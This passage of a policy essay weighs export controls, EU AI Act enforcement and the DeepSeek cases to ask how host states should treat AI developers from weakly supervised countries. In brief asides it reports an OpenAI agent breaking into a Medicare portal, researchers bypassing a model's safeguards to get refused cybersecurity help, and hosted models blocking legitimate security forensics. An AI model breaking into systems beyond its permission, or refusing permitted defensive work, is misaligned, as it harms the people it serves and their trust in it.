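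Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The penalty for continuing without one is to "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift, so an operator may have trouble working out what it would be violating. Katten also finds that the rule contradicts itself on recommender systems. The operative text exempts them, but the introduction suggests that existing operators will need a licence after the 90 days.

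BIS may still settle these points. It put the rule into force as an interim measure and is taking comments until January 2027. It has promised to review applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on direct sales to restricted companies, where it presumes it will refuse applications for most advanced chips.

### Five countries under closer watch

The same rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for, unless the recipient is based in the United States or has a US parent. None of the five countries is under a US arms embargo. BIS chose them because it sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will end up with restricted users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Holland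 & Knight describes a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

When BIS reviews an application for one of the five, it considers US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026). The last two criteria are the closest the rule comes to an oversight test, because they concern what a foreign government does. If that government does better on them, companies there could find it easier to get chips.

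But the criteria measure supervision of chips, not of AI developers. Malaysia could meet them by tracing every imported chip without requiring any safety testing of models, and an excellent AI safety regulator that never checked customs records would do little to help it qualify. The criteria also apply to individual licences, so a government that meets them is not automatically removed from the list.

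Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. A US reviewer might reward this kind of measure. That report does not show that American pressure caused it, and Malaysia has its own reasons to want the figures.

Headquarters still matter here because of the exception for US companies. Two data centres on the same street in Malaysia, under the same Malaysian supervisors, can face different rules if only one is American. The exception applies only if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the products, quantities and parties involved, and the American data centre still needs a licence to serve restricted companies above the threshold.

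BIS reserves harsher measures for governments that look away. The rule's summary states that the Commerce Department will monitor for "countries that tolerate evasion" and will consider several responses:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips sent there;
- a lower status in the US export-control system;
- temporary export bans on the foreign companies and people involved, or their addition to the Entity List, which restricts what they can receive from the United States.

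This somewhat resembles the penalties in the International AI Organization plan, because a whole country could lose trade over its government's failure to supervise. But BIS would punish a government for letting companies evade an American rule, so a country that neglected AI safety entirely would face no penalty as long as it kept restricted customers out of its data centres. The list is also only a warning of measures the department might take, and it sets no threshold for taking them.

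### The tiered rule of 2025

An earlier US plan, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gave foreign governments and companies more ways to improve their position. The Biden administration issued the plan, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in January 2025. The rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and divided countries into three groups.

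| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18 allies and partners, including Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom | No individual licence needed |
| Middle group | Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Licences available up to a national limit |
| Restricted | Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Presumption of refusal |

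A middle-group country had a limit of 790,000,000 TPP, or about 50,000 H100 chips. It could double that limit through certain government-to-government steps, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that a certified middle-group company would have access to more than six times the amount otherwise allowed for its entire country, if it met the compliance conditions and reassessed its business with embargoed countries.

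The Diffusion Rule exempted small orders from its limits. A customer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence (Mondaq, 2025), equal to about 1,700 H100 chips. This is more than twice the new threshold, but the earlier number applied to chips shipped to a customer, while the new one applies to computing power that restricted companies can use. The rule also required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, but exempted open-weight models.

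The rule treated the middle group much as a conditional-access scheme would, by allowing more chips in return for government commitments and good company security practices. It did little for the restricted group, whose members had no comparable way to qualify for more. Whether the incentives would have worked is unknown, because BIS announced in May 2025, around when companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and US partners. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the earlier one, including the three groups and the control on model parameters.

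### When the home regulator improves

The main weakness of a headquarters test is that it gives a restricted country no reason to supervise its developers better. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the list of restricted countries, Country Group D:5, follows US arms embargoes, which the State Department declares. Katten names 24 countries on the list, besides Macau, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney counts 22. Even if a listed country's government supervised its AI developers well, they would remain restricted until the State Department lifted the embargo.

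In the certification example, which uses invented figures, country B had a reason to pay for oversight only because it would otherwise lose sales worth 50. Under a headquarters test, B loses those sales whether or not it supervises its developers. Oversight is again worth only 4 to B and still costs 12, so B doesn't pay for it.

Case-by-case review softens this slightly, because an official deciding on a licence could count good supervision in a developer's favour, and perhaps some will. But a government is unlikely to spend years building a regulator because an official in Washington might take it into account.

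The test also does not cover badly supervised developers from countries that are not under embargo. A company from a country with no AI law can rent as many chips as it likes in Europe, provided it does not serve restricted customers. The same rule would not have stopped OpenAI's agent from entering the Medicare portal, because OpenAI is American. Australia would need a different measure to address that problem.

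Supporters can fairly answer that this restriction was meant to keep military capability from rivals, not to improve AI regulators. For that purpose, a government's intentions matter more than the quality of its inspections. Supporters therefore disagree with those who would judge oversight about which danger the restriction should address. A good home regulator reduces the risk of an accident in a careless laboratory, but a better one may make no difference if the danger is the home state itself.

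The military argument would be more convincing if the United States applied it consistently. In January 2026 BIS moved to case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau of chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100. A Chinese company can therefore apply to buy the kind of chips that the November rule makes it hard to rent. The January conditions concern supply, the recipient's security, and testing, not how well China supervises AI. But once the United States accepts that conditions can make such a sale safe enough, it is harder to argue that no improvement in supervision could ever make access safe enough.

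BIS could keep restricting access by headquarters while rewarding countries that improve their oversight. It already weighs export controls and cooperation when it considers chip exports to Malaysia or Brazil. It could do the same for developers from restricted countries by giving weight to whether their home regulator shares accident reports and lets foreign specialists examine a laboratory's records. For China, this would require trust that barely exists between the two governments, and Washington might reasonably refuse to rely on it when military risks are involved. The idea is more promising for smaller countries on the list, whose developers pose less of a military threat and whose governments may have more to gain from cooperating.

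## The case for regulating each service, whatever its home state

Both a certification scheme and a headquarters test can shut a careful developer out of a market because of its home government. Another view is that a host state should examine the service and its provider, and disregard the home state's failings. A developer from any country could then sell there if it met the host's conditions.

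Regulating each service gives developers a way to respond to a refusal, such as repairing a security flaw or handing over test results. Host states also benefit because the rules cover companies from friendly countries too, so OpenAI and DeepSeek would face the same conditions. The host would also not have to tell a foreign government that its regulator is not good enough.

Regulating each service would take a lot more work. If 30 countries each examined 20 developers, they would carry out 600 examinations, many of them repeats. Each host would also need evidence from companies with no office on its territory. The European Union's AI Act has a detailed procedure for getting that evidence.

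### How the EU deals with a foreign provider

The procedure applies to general-purpose models, the versatile systems behind chatbots and many other products. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also conduct adversarial testing, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

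These duties are the same for European and foreign companies. A foreign provider has one more, which comes first:

1. The provider appoints a representative. Under Article 54, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces, a provider established outside the EU must do so in writing before it puts a model on the EU market. The representative checks the provider's technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions, as *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models* explains.
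2. The Commission requests information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask for the provider's documents and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider or its representative has to reply.
3. The AI Office tests the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the replies are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API, or to its source code.
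4. The Commission requests changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only after a test has raised serious concern. For a withdrawal, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding.
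5. The Commission imposes a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can incur a fine for breaking the rules, withholding information or access, or ignoring a request to withdraw its model. It can respond to the preliminary findings first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

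A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30 per cent of its annual turnover.

All five steps depend on the provider complying. Article 93 lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. But the article does not oblige an app store or network operator to cut the service off.

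The duty to appoint a representative has precedents in EU rules on data protection, online platforms and medical devices (Friedl, 2025). But under *Article 54* of the AI Act, a provider that releases a model under a free licence and publishes its parameters and architecture needs a representative only if the model poses systemic risk. A foreign developer can therefore offer a less powerful open-weight model in the EU without anyone there to answer for it, though the duties on copyright and training data still apply.

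### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A regulation on how it tests models and conducts proceedings that can lead to fines came into force eight days later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm acts as a representative for model providers, so it saw the process firsthand. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. In the first, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. It sent the second to more than 30 companies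 that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

The Commission has not named the companies that received requests, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab 48 reports that the 30 companies' replies were about safety, which does not match Mondaq's account.

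Public statements have been tougher. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

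The information requests bear out Regnier's statement that the Act was no longer just a set of rules on paper, but no withdrawal, fine or test under Article 92 appears to have become public by early December. Nobody knows yet whether a provider without European offices would obey a request to withdraw its model. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. That delay would cover the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

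### Three actions against DeepSeek

Data-protection authorities have already acted against a foreign AI company that has no local office. DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it stores users' requests and uploaded files in China, and in 2025 authorities in Italy, South Korea and Berlin each took action against its app.

Italy moved fastest. On 28 January its data-protection authority gave two DeepSeek companies 20 days to explain how they used Italians' data, according to Telegraf.news' *Китайский чат-бот DeepSeek заблокировали в Италии. По какой причине?*. The authority blocked the app before the end of the month, citing a lack of information. South Korea's authority announced in mid-February that new downloads had stopped, after DeepSeek admitted neglecting some of the country's data rules. Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters round-up, describes both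 cases.

Berlin's case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. On 6 May, Berlin's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending data to China or remove its app from German stores, according to BlnBDI's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025). DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

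| | Italy | South Korea | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Too little information about the use of personal data | Failure to follow some rules on personal data | Unlawful transfers of personal data to China (GDPR, Article 46(1)) |
| Channel | The app | New downloads of the app | Apple's and Google's app stores in Germany |
| DeepSeek's response | Did not satisfy the authority | Admitted the failure | Refused to comply |
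| What stayed available | Open-weight copies of its models | Installed apps and open-weight copies | Everything |
| Latest known position | No reported end to the block by January 2026 | Service available again since the end of April 2025 | Apple and Google have refused to block the app; the authority plans a complaint |

Berlin achieved the least because the app stores made the decision. Apple and Google had to review Berlin's report but could reject it. Doing so would have been much riskier under the US law on TikTok, which includes penalties for app stores. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that Google said in August it did not intend to remove the app. BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the authority's annual report, confirms that both companies refused. The authority planned to use the stores' internal complaint procedure next, and could then take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement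 body. *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre* contrasts the refusal with how quickly Apple has blocked apps in China when the authorities there objected.

Authorities normally punish GDPR breaches with fines, and a block through the Digital Services Act would be new, according to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*. The Berlin authority may have turned to the app stores because DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, which could have made a fine hard to collect.

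A local establishment gives the authorities someone to pursue but does not guarantee a quick result. Ireland's data-protection authority found TikTok's transfers of data to China unlawful. The transfers were continuing in December 2025 while a court considered the matter, according to BlnBDI's *TikTok muss Nutzer:innen über Datenübermittlungen nach China informieren* (2025).

DeepSeek negotiated with regulators when it wanted to, even without a local office. Besides the data-protection block, Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users that it could produce false information. It closed the case after the company made binding commitments, Newsmax reports. Adding a warning is much easier for the company, though, than keeping European users' data out of China. South Korea got DeepSeek to make a change in about ten weeks, without any reported help from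 a Chinese regulator.

These cases are good evidence that a host state can pressure a company from outside, but they concerned personal data. None of the three authorities had to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether the developer was hiding a laboratory accident.

In the Berlin case, a rule about one service also led the regulator to assess the legal system of DeepSeek's home state. Under the GDPR, a company can send data to a country if the EU has issued an adequacy decision, which finds that country's protection good enough, or if the company uses additional safeguards. China has no adequacy decision. The Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected that Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and that users there lack enforceable rights. DeepSeek cannot change Chinese law, though it could perhaps keep the data in Europe.

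### Letting developers choose an overseer

Many countries could not afford to test every model themselves. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators to do the testing and require AI companies to hire one. Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably have to hire such a regulator itself. Hadfield and Clark published an earlier version of the plan in 2019. Their reason for it is that governments lack the technical skill to turn laws into tests, but if industry writes the tests, it also makes choices about values that elected governments should make.

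In their scheme, a government first sets the result it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. A private regulator gets a licence by showing that its methods achieve that result. It can then set its own rules, monitor its clients and punish violations. The government audits the private regulators and tries to keep them honest and competing.

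A country can regulate a service without the developer's home state taking part. Suppose country A decides that bookkeeping software may make no more than five serious tax errors in 10,000 returns, and licenses two private regulators. The developer in country B hires one of them, which regularly samples the model's answers. The accountant in A could then use her app even if B had no AI regulator. Private regulators would need a licence from each country where they worked, but countries could agree to recognise one another's tests. If all 30 countries in the earlier example accepted the same tests, 20 examinations could replace 600.

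Developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this, which should work for tax errors because they are frequent enough to count, but is harder for disasters, which are rare. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a major accident at 1 per cent a year, and a lax one lets it rise to 5 per cent. The chance of five years without an accident is about 95 per cent under the strict regulator (0.99⁵) and still 77 per cent under the lax one (0.95⁵). A government that looked only at results would probably see two clean records and could not tell which regulator was good. It would have to examine how the regulators worked, which would require some of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

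Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their scheme will not suit every circumstance. The private regulator also depends on the developer to let it into the developer's laboratory. A can revoke X's licence if X is careless, but neither A nor X can search a building in B.

### Providers beyond the host state's reach

This approach is harder to apply when a developer in B offers a free app in A, has no staff or money in A, and keeps all its records in B, whose government refuses to help.

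A regulator could not collect a fine from a company with no assets within its reach. The EU's authorised representative is supposed to help with such companies. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* says the role exists so that someone in the EU can always give the authorities information about compliance. But a provider that ignores the law may never appoint a representative. *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models* explains that a representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. The resignation warns the Office, but it also removes the Office's local contact when it has the most questions.

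This may not matter much for a product on sale, because A can threaten to withdraw it. If the developer values its users in A, it has a reason to cooperate. If it does not, A can order a block and protect most of its residents without B's help, although some will get around it.

Evidence is harder to get. By testing a model through an API, A can learn how it responds to dangerous requests, but not who could steal its parameters or what went wrong during training. The EU deals with part of this problem by making it punishable to refuse access, so the Commission does not have to prove what the provider was hiding. False answers are harder to deal with because the Commission needs other evidence to expose them. Whistleblowers can help, as can a victim's own records, like the server logs in the Medicare case, but the victim first has to know there is something to check.

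B could also forbid its developers to give records to foreign authorities. A would then have to accept weaker evidence or exclude a company that was willing to comply. The rule would still apply equally to every provider, but it would work much like an oversight-based restriction, because B's government would have caused the exclusion. A developer might avoid exclusion by keeping its records in another country, if B allowed it. An oversight-based restriction would need some form of exemption for individual companies, because it too could exclude a willing company on account of its government.

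The home state's cooperation becomes indispensable when the danger is inside the laboratory and the developer has no business to lose in the host's market. Testing ChatGPT, for instance, would not have revealed the Medicare breach. Regulators of a large market can get some information about what happens inside a laboratory. Article 92 lets the AI Office ask about internal testing and safeguards, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. It is less clear how far those rules apply to an experimental model that never goes on sale. OpenAI has to consider its European customers when it decides whether to answer, but a developer that sells nothing in Europe has no such incentive, and only its home state can search its records or stop a training run.

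## The case for keeping access open

Certification, headquarters tests and product rules can all cause a developer to lose customers or computing power. Defenders of open access think this usually does more harm than good, however badly the home state supervises. Most of them accept some limits. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, wants the United States to export computing power to the world but not to China, and other American critics of new controls accept restrictions on foreign militaries and sanctioned companies.

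Much of the published criticism concerns the Remote Access Security Act, a US bill that would give BIS explicit authority over the remote use of export-controlled technology, such as chips rented through a cloud. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), and the Senate was considering it in July. Supporters such as FDD Action, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), want to stop foreign adversaries from renting technology they are not allowed to buy. The bill addresses US security and foreign policy rather than how well a home state supervises its developers, so only some objections to it also apply to an oversight-based restriction.

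### Customers who buy elsewhere

Glueck (2026) makes the commercial objection most forcefully in *How we win*. He is an executive vice president of Oracle, a US company that rents out the kind of computing power the bill covers. He expects customers who cannot get American services to turn to Chinese ones. Their money would pay for Chinese data centres, and switching back would become too expensive once their software depended on Chinese systems. He cites the precedent of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, which won much of the world's telecoms market with low prices and state-backed finance. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* adds that users supply data and feedback, so a developer that gains customers can also improve its models faster.

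Glueck claims that the bill would lock US infrastructure out of 30 to 45 per cent of the global market, but does not show how he reached that figure. He reads the bill as a ban on all cloud services for all Chinese customers, and for any other customer that employs a Chinese national. But the bill would authorise BIS to write rules. *The Remote Access Security Act and ENFORCE Act*, a supporters' letter from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls this authority "narrow and targeted". The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, even considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The rule that BIS issued in November applies only above a threshold and exempts shopping recommendations. Glueck's figure looks like a worst case, though he is right that the bill itself does not mention chips or set an amount of computing power.

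Supporters of restriction also doubt that China could serve the customers America turned away. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that US production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, or 0.9 to 2.3 per cent of the US total. A supplier of that size could not soon take over 30 per cent of the world market, so many excluded customers would have to wait or make do with less.

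Rented American chips are valuable to Chinese companies for the same reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) cites a press report that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had secured access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud provider. If these were B200s, they would equal about 10,000 B300s on BIS's measure of performance. This one rental contract would then provide as much computing performance as 6 to 16 per cent of Huawei's estimated annual output.

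This advantage may not last. The American Conservative mentions reports that a Chinese developer used Chinese-made chips to train a model released in June, and that the model may match one of the best American systems at cybersecurity. Vidyanand Choudhary of the University of California, Irvine, writes in The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) that Beijing is reportedly preparing to limit foreign access to China's best models while second-tier Chinese companies pursue customers abroad. Excluded customers might therefore get an inferior product, but Glueck thinks "good enough" AI would satisfy many of them.

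Blocking foreign models also has costs at home. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes two industry letters written in July 2026, when US policymakers were considering measures against Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies wrote that such models strengthen competition. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies warned that a ban would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign rivals could still use any model. They cited a survey of Y Combinator's own network in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, though not necessarily Chinese ones. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in these models, because it sells the chips used to run them.

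The main danger of an oversight-based restriction is that developers can replace what they lose, which removes the pressure on their home state. In the invented example of the certification scheme, country B stands to lose sales worth 50, and supervision costs it 8 more than it saves at home. If its developers could replace sales worth more than 42 in countries outside the scheme, B would accept the ban and keep its weak regulator. The certified countries would lose the trade and gain only whatever protection the ban gave their own residents.

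### What a cloud provider can see

Keeping a developer on foreign machines may also be safer than expelling it. An opinion article in DC Journal argues that a well-run cloud service does not have to trust its customers. It can check the serial numbers of its chips, allow inspections of its sites and cut off customers after a breach. The provider learns something about the developer, and the government that regulates the provider can ask for that information or order the provider to act on it.

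A developer that loses access may move to machines in a country where nobody inspects them, or release an open-weight model, which no cloud provider can switch off. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a similar incentive in the tiered US rule of 2025, which exempted open-weight models and so gave countries in the middle tier a reason to favour them.

Supporters of restriction can answer that the supervision described in DC Journal is often missing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* says that Chinese entities used restricted computing power undetected, and calls for know-your-customer checks with reports to federal authorities. Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. Such rentals were legal under US law at the time, so customers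 had no need to hide them, and providers who knew who their customers were had no duty to tell anyone.

Even a careful provider may not know whether a customer is training a dangerous model or a harmless one, though it knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Its influence also depends on being willing to end the contract. A host state that promised never to cut anyone off would have little to bargain with, so the safety argument supports conditional access, such as the data-centre licence that Trager and colleagues propose, better than it supports unconditional access.

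Hugging Face recently used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the hosted models it tried had blocked the work, according to the Atlantic Council. It ran the model on its own systems, so it did not have to send its security records to China. An import ban covering all AI from badly supervised countries could take such tools away from defenders, while attackers would probably ignore it.

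### Countries without the means to supervise

A state needs engineers, money and computing power to supervise a developer of advanced AI, and many states lack all of them. A Substack essay by okhodjaev, written for banks and public bodies in Central Asia, describes how dependent such states are. It cites a US Federal Reserve assessment that the United States controls about 74 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 14 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent. These shares are rough because the underlying data cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity.

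okhodjaev separates two kinds of dependence. A bank that relies on a foreign model can lose access to it, and even with perfect access the bank may be unable to check whether the model does what its provider claims. The essay is about US controls, but the second problem is important for an oversight test as well. A country that cannot check a foreign company's claims would probably struggle to check a domestic developer's, so a strict test would fail many poor countries even if their governments were willing to supervise.

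A ban on buying AI from uncertified countries would do little harm to most poor countries, because they have no large AI developers, although it would hurt start-ups there that hoped to sell abroad. A ban on selling chips and models to uncertified countries would do much more damage. For example, a bank that used a foreign model to assess loans could lose it because its government had not built a regulator for an industry the country did not have. That would be unfair, and it would not make anyone abroad noticeably safer.

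Supporters of certification can partly answer this objection. Under their plan, the International AI Organization would monitor developers for governments that asked for help. The plan could also require a regulator only in countries with a developer large enough to need one, so most poor countries would qualify at almost no cost. Neither measure exists yet, and governments may not fund the first.

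A country might be left out because of its alliances as well as a lack of money. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected a club limited to US allies to exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments are less closely aligned with the United States. Even excellent AI regulation would not qualify them for such a club. Rich countries object to such groupings too. Portugal and Austria complained when the 2025 US rule put them in the middle group with most of the world, according to okhodjaev.

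In one respect, okhodjaev's essay supports those who want an official list. It argues that a published framework, even an unequal one, is easier for a country to live with than case-by-case decisions, because the country can dispute it and plan around it. A government that fails a test because it has no inspectors can hire some, but it would not know what to correct if it lost access without being told why.

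### Safety as a cover for other aims

In June 2026, BIS issued an unexplained order requiring Anthropic to cut off two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted 18 days.

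The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government did not publish a specific threat or the criteria it used. It lifted the controls after Anthropic accepted conditions in a private negotiation, so other developers cannot tell what it would require of them.

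Critics had some reason to suspect other motives. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it normally uses for foreign adversaries, and the dispute was in court. Politico quoted an unnamed White House official who called export controls "a last resort" and complained that Anthropic had resisted hours of pleas to cooperate. No public evidence shows that the order was a punishment or a favour to a competitor, but outsiders cannot rule out either possibility without published criteria. A similar problem arose two weeks later, according to okhodjaev, when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to about twenty vetted organisations during a government review. An internal memo described officials approving customers one by one, but the White House later denied giving any approval.

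Choudhary fears that the Remote Access Security Act would make such episodes more likely. The House version covers foreign users in friendly countries as well as hostile ones, and he calls "foreign policy" an "elastic standard" for restricting them. The Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about planned rules and their likely economic effects, but would not need its approval. He expects companies unsure of the law to refuse more customers than necessary, long before a court can interpret it.

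Governments could interpret "inadequate oversight" just as loosely. A government that wanted to shield its own AI companies could put a competitor's home country on a list, citing gaps in that country's AI law. It could also offer to remove the country in return for a concession on farm goods. Every country's oversight has gaps, so the government would always have some evidence for the listing.

Most of these critics want to limit the power, not abolish it. The Atlantic Council calls for executive reforms now and a statute that would bind later administrations. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe AI, as long as they follow a fair and transparent legal process. Choudhary would keep the bill but add clear computing thresholds, deadlines for licences, appeals or advisory opinions, protection for companies that check their customers in good faith, and regular reviews. The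 bill's supporters see less need for such changes. McCormick, one of its sponsors, says it applies equal scrutiny to buying and remote access "when national security risks are present" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025).

Choudhary's safeguards would make abuse easier to expose and challenge, but a government could still apply good criteria more strictly to rivals than to allies. How it treats an ally whose regulators have the same failings as a rival's would be better evidence of its motives than the wording of its law.

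### Evidence that could change minds

Both sides make predictions that others could check. The table gives facts that should make each side reconsider.

| Dispute | Should persuade defenders of open access | Should persuade supporters of restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | A year after a cut-off, most excluded developers have found neither comparable computing power nor new customers | They have replaced most of what they lost, and their home state has not changed its oversight |
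| Safety | Audits find that cloud providers cannot identify the companies training large models on their machines | Providers' reports have led authorities to stop dangerous projects, and expelled developers have moved to places without inspections |
| Fairness | Poor countries ask for help with monitoring, receive it and pass the test | The help has no funding, and countries without large developers lose chips or models anyway |
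| Abuse | The listing state names an ally with the same failings and removes a rival that corrects them | New listings coincide with trade disputes, or a country meets the published criteria and stays on the list |

The November rule should produce the first evidence on the commercial and safety disputes. After the February 2027 deadline for existing data centres, BIS could track how many restricted customers leave and where they go. Because the rule does not offer to restore access in return for better oversight, it cannot show whether a home state would accept that exchange. Evidence on fairness and abuse would have to come from a country that published an oversight list and then had to decide whether to include a friendly state.

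## How other fields list countries with weak supervision

No government has published a list of countries with weak AI oversight, but aviation, finance, fishing and auditing all have procedures that penalise a country's companies for the failings of its authorities. The EU bans airlines whose home regulators it considers inadequate, and can refuse fish from countries that do not police their fleets. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes the names of countries with weak controls. Under a 2020 US law, Chinese companies faced being barred from American stock exchanges because China would not let US inspectors examine their auditors.

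### Banning a country's airlines

An airline gets its operating certificate from its own country's aviation authority, and other countries mostly rely on that authority to check its pilots, maintenance and aircraft. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) lets the EU ban airlines from flying there when it no longer trusts those checks. The European Commission keeps the list of banned airlines and can add a single airline or every airline certified in one country.

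For a country-wide ban, the Commission considers whether the authority lacks the ability or the willingness to deal with safety problems. The regulation names several kinds of evidence:

- The authority did not cooperate when European officials raised concerns about one of its airlines.
- It cannot enforce international standards, judging by audits from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets them, or by bans in other countries.
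- Airlines hold its certificates but have their main place of business elsewhere.
- It cannot oversee the aircraft on its own register.

Refusing to cooperate is therefore a ground in itself, even for an authority with plenty of inspectors.

The Commission must consider at least every three months whether to change the list. Before it bans an airline, it discloses the main facts and lets the airline read the file, reply in writing and speak to a committee of experts from the member states, according to the June 2026 update reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026). In an emergency, it can impose the ban first and bring it to the committee within ten working days. The regulation guarantees a hearing to the airline but not to the authority overseeing it, although the Commission also consults authorities.

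Officials also visit countries to decide whether to impose or lift bans, and a European Commission (2009) report describes fact-finding missions to more than ten countries in the list's first three years. According to Europalov, the Commission concluded in June 2025 that a remote review of Armenia's reforms would not settle its doubts. It planned a visit and left the existing ban on Armenian airlines in place.

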